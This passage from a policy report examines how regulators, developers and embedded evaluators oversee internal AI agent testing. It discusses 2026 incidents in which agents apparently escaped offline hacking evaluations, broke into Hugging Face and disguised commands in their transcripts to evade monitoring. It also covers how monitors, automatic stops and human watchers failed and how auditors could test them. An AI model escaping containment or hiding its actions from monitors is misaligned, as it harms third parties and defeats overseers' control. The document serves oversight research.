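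NIST, NSA and CISA recommend preparing for shutdowns by deciding in advance how to respond to particular scenarios and building software that enforces those decisions automatically. For example, a tester might specify that any outside connection from an offline test ends the run. Testers should also be able to block, contain or terminate an agent's activity quickly after an incident or a near-miss. A failed escape attempt could therefore be reason enough to stop an agent.

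Before activity resumes, the organisation should verify and strengthen containment. Repairing the known fault may not be enough. OpenAI resumed evaluations on 7 July, and agents got out through a different flaw the next day. According to Johnson, the guidance also recommends that senior executives be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after staff have informed them of the risks. That would help settle who is responsible, but an executive with a release date to meet also has a reason to restart early.

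The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Organisations should set up a channel through which outsiders can report incidents to them. This could help a developer learn of a break-in sooner, if the victim can tell whose agent it was. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July without knowing that the intruder came from OpenAI.

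The agencies also advise drills, severity scores, and partnerships with independent auditors and evaluators. They list the scores as an area for future work, so for now two testers could rate the same escape differently. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists monitoring, evidence collection, and the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users as further work. It is a bulletin about a meeting in May with more than 400 participants.

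The NSA "strongly" encourages organisations to adopt the practices, but adoption is voluntary. Other laws can still give a voluntary standard some force. California, for instance, requires large developers to publish how they incorporate national standards into their safety frameworks.

### What California requires during internal testing

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, is one of the few laws that apply to a model before its release. Its main duties fall on developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The developer must also send summaries of its internal risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three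 months or on another reasonable schedule.

The Act doesn't define "internal use", so some training runs or evaluations may not count. It also sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, which must involve a single incident that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. None of the 2026 break-ins is known to have come near that threshold.

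Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the definition requires physical injury or catastrophic harm. One part covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A lawyer could argue that this part covers the OpenAI agents that disguised commands in their transcripts during a hacking evaluation. The attack on Hugging Face would not be reportable merely because agents broke into another company.

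The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer that writes a monitoring rule into its framework is legally bound to follow it, so it has a reason to put its most specific promises elsewhere. OpenAI's 30-minute limits come from a separate announcement. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Californian requirement. That framework applies its risk process to models released to outsiders and only "in some cases" to internal ones, for risks from circumventing oversight. However, the Act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. It also protects employees, who are often the only people who know that a monitor was off, when they report certain dangers.

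### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, does not cover ordinary internal tests. It requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, while they are in use. An agent in a hacking test is not normally a high-risk system under the Act. Article 2 also excludes from the Act any research, testing and development done before a system or model reaches the market or enters service.

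That exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. For certain high-risk systems, Article 60 requires suitably qualified people to oversee the trial. A hacking test that deliberately gives the agent internet access is closer to the definition of real-world testing than a test that was meant to be offline but connected by accident. Neither fits the definition well, because in both the testers intend the agent to attack simulated targets.

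A different part of the Act applies to developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a category that includes the most capable models. These developers must evaluate the models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those from development, and report serious incidents. It is less clear how far these duties apply to a model before its release, because the exclusion for testing covers models as well as systems.

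The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers a way to show that they comply. Its signatories agree to manage systemic risk throughout a model's life, assign responsibility for it within the company and, in many cases, use independent external evaluators. If a serious cybersecurity breach involves the model, they must file a first report within five days. The Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show compliance in some other way.

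Neither California nor the EU requires a person to watch an internal test run or to stop one within a set time. Their rules rely mostly on documents about risk and reports made after something has gone badly wrong.

### Bills before the US Congress

Three major federal proposals would go further, though none had become law by 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

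Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, but it requires independent verification, a provision OpenAI has backed, as Singh notes. Without a standard, verifiers could establish whether a company keeps its own promises, but not whether those promises are good enough. That would still be useful for live oversight, because outsiders can rarely confirm even that a monitor was running.

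Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The tests would already be over by then, so the approval process would cover them only if the regulator asked how the company had conducted them.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It is the proposal most likely to put an outsider near a running test. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If this covered internal tests, a company whose agent broke into someone else's server would have a financial reason to notice the break-in early, whatever its own rules required. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

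### The developers' case for checking themselves

Developers have a good argument that they know their own systems better than outsiders do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies, holds that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but not replace it, because internal teams know their systems in depth. Apollo Research, which wants more outside checking, concedes that developers have far more context for investigating their own training runs than an outsider could feasibly gain. For example, someone new to a hacking test may not know which attacks it permits.

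Secrecy also makes checking difficult. Transcripts can reveal how a company trains its models, and a description of its monitors could help an attacker or a later model evade them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators need privacy too, for instance to keep their test questions from the developer. A developer that knew in advance which breaches an auditor would plant could adjust its monitors to catch only those.

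Outside checks also take time. A longer assessment lets evaluators design their own tests and repeat the ones that fail, but it costs more and can delay a release. During an incident, waiting for an outsider's consent could be dangerous, which is a reason to let staff stop a run at once but a much weaker reason to let them restart it without an outside check.

Apollo Research responds to concerns about secrecy by arguing that an independent evaluator can examine sensitive material and publish only the conclusion. On expertise, it argues that detecting a model that secretly works against its developer takes skills that product teams don't need, and that a specialist organisation can build these skills by working with several companies. These replies are reasonable, but the public would then have to trust the evaluator instead of the developer. Apollo also has a stake in the argument, because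 it would do this work and sells its own monitoring product.

Critics cited by Johnson think Anthropic and OpenAI depend too heavily on a few little-known organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't use established cybersecurity firms. Such firms know more about tracing an intrusion, but interpreting an agent's reasoning is newer work. A team with both kinds of experience would probably do better than a team with only one.

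### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with access to its systems, staff and documents, instead of testing a finished model from outside. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on company procedures that an outsider can't observe just by sending questions to a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use and how staff respond to worrying behaviour.

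This is convincing about the kind of access an evaluator needs, but it is weaker evidence that an embedded evaluator would have prevented the attack. OpenAI's own staff saw an agent using the message board in May and missed its importance, and an outsider could have done the same. An evaluator would have had a better chance of preventing the attack by asking why the monitors OpenAI used on other work weren't running on ExploitGym.

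In September the leaders of frontier companies committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the commitment may achieve little if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments that cover the monitoring of internal agents, their security permissions and the alignment of the models. It also recommends detailed public reports at least quarterly and a clear route for escalating concerns.

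OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's agreement, under which six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months, across training, evaluations and internal use. They will investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them, and whether reasoning relevant to such attempts would be detectable. Their access has agreed limits, but Apollo may explain those limits publicly.

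Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements and considers the partners credible. But he argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September. OpenAI instead presents them as meeting its commitments under the separate White House Accord, a claim Mowshowitz finds plausible.

Even with full access, six embedded evaluators could check whether the oversight system works but could not do the live monitoring themselves. Working 40 hours a week for 17 weeks, they would have about 4,080 hours in total, enough to look at roughly 245,000 transcripts for one minute each. Anthropic's August search covered nearly 2,000 times as many.

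Their independence is also at risk when the company decides whom to invite. As Singh recounts, METR acknowledged that concern about whether developers would invite future investigations had influenced its judgements while it drafted and redacted its Hugging Face report, though it stands by its substantive conclusions. A legal right of access would remove some of this pressure, as would a contract that a developer can't end because it dislikes a finding.

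### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. On 20 October METR published its assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which shows what access to unpublished material can change.

METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The argument from limited capabilities weakens as models become more capable, so Anthropic could not assume that the same conclusion would hold for its next model.

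METR saw examples missing from the public version, and they led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader with only the published material would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much. That reader also can't judge how serious the weaknesses were or whether METR weighed them correctly.

The review concerned catastrophic risk in general, not the supervision of individual test runs, but live oversight depends most on the monitoring part of Anthropic's case. Outside scrutiny had already led Anthropic to find its fourth break-in, which it discovered while gathering material for METR's separate investigation of the incidents.

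### Evidence that live oversight works

An outsider needs claims specific enough to test in order to verify a company's oversight. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose such claims for internal use of agents, including that monitors cover every setting where agents work, would detect an agent operating outside the company's control, and are trustworthy. The proposal deliberately leaves out sandboxes and other barriers, so an evaluator would have to check those separately.

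The claim that every run is monitored is the easiest to test. Every run uses computing time, so the auditor can list runs from the company's computing records and look for a monitor log matching each one. A list from the monitoring team would be no use, because it would omit the same runs that the monitor missed. If the auditor drew 300 runs at random and found a log for all of them, they could be 95% confident that less than about 1% of runs were unmonitored. In a company with a million runs, there could still be about 10,000 unmonitored ones, all from a single dangerous evaluation. The auditor should therefore also sample runs from each evaluation and training environment.

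Measuring response times requires several timestamps: the agent's first forbidden action, the first flag, the page to staff, the moment a person opened the transcript, the decision, and the last thing the agent or its programs did. A company that published only the time from page to decision would leave out the period before the page, when an agent might go undetected for days. Averages can also hide slow responses. If staff settle nine alerts in five minutes each and take three hours over the tenth, the average is 22.5 minutes, which is within a 30-minute limit even though the tenth alert exceeded it by two and a half hours.

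Drills can test whether the monitor, the staff and the stop mechanism work together. Someone outside the monitoring team would plant a breach in a harmless run without warning the staff on duty, then record whether they stopped it and how much the agent did first. If staff caught all 20 planted breaches, their true miss rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. Catching 60 out of 60 would lower that limit to about 5%. Some drills should also disable the automatic stop, because OpenAI's failed in September.

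If a company relies on a person to watch runs, the auditor would also need the staff schedule, the number of runs assigned to each watcher and the length of the shifts. Planting breaches to see whether watchers notice them gives better evidence of attention than a login record, which shows only that someone was at a screen. Records of past stops would show whether watchers used their authority and whether a manager overruled them.

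The auditor should read the alerts that staff dismissed and the reasons they gave at the time. OpenAI's handling of its 27 June alert could look good in a table of response times, even though staff wrongly let the evaluation continue.
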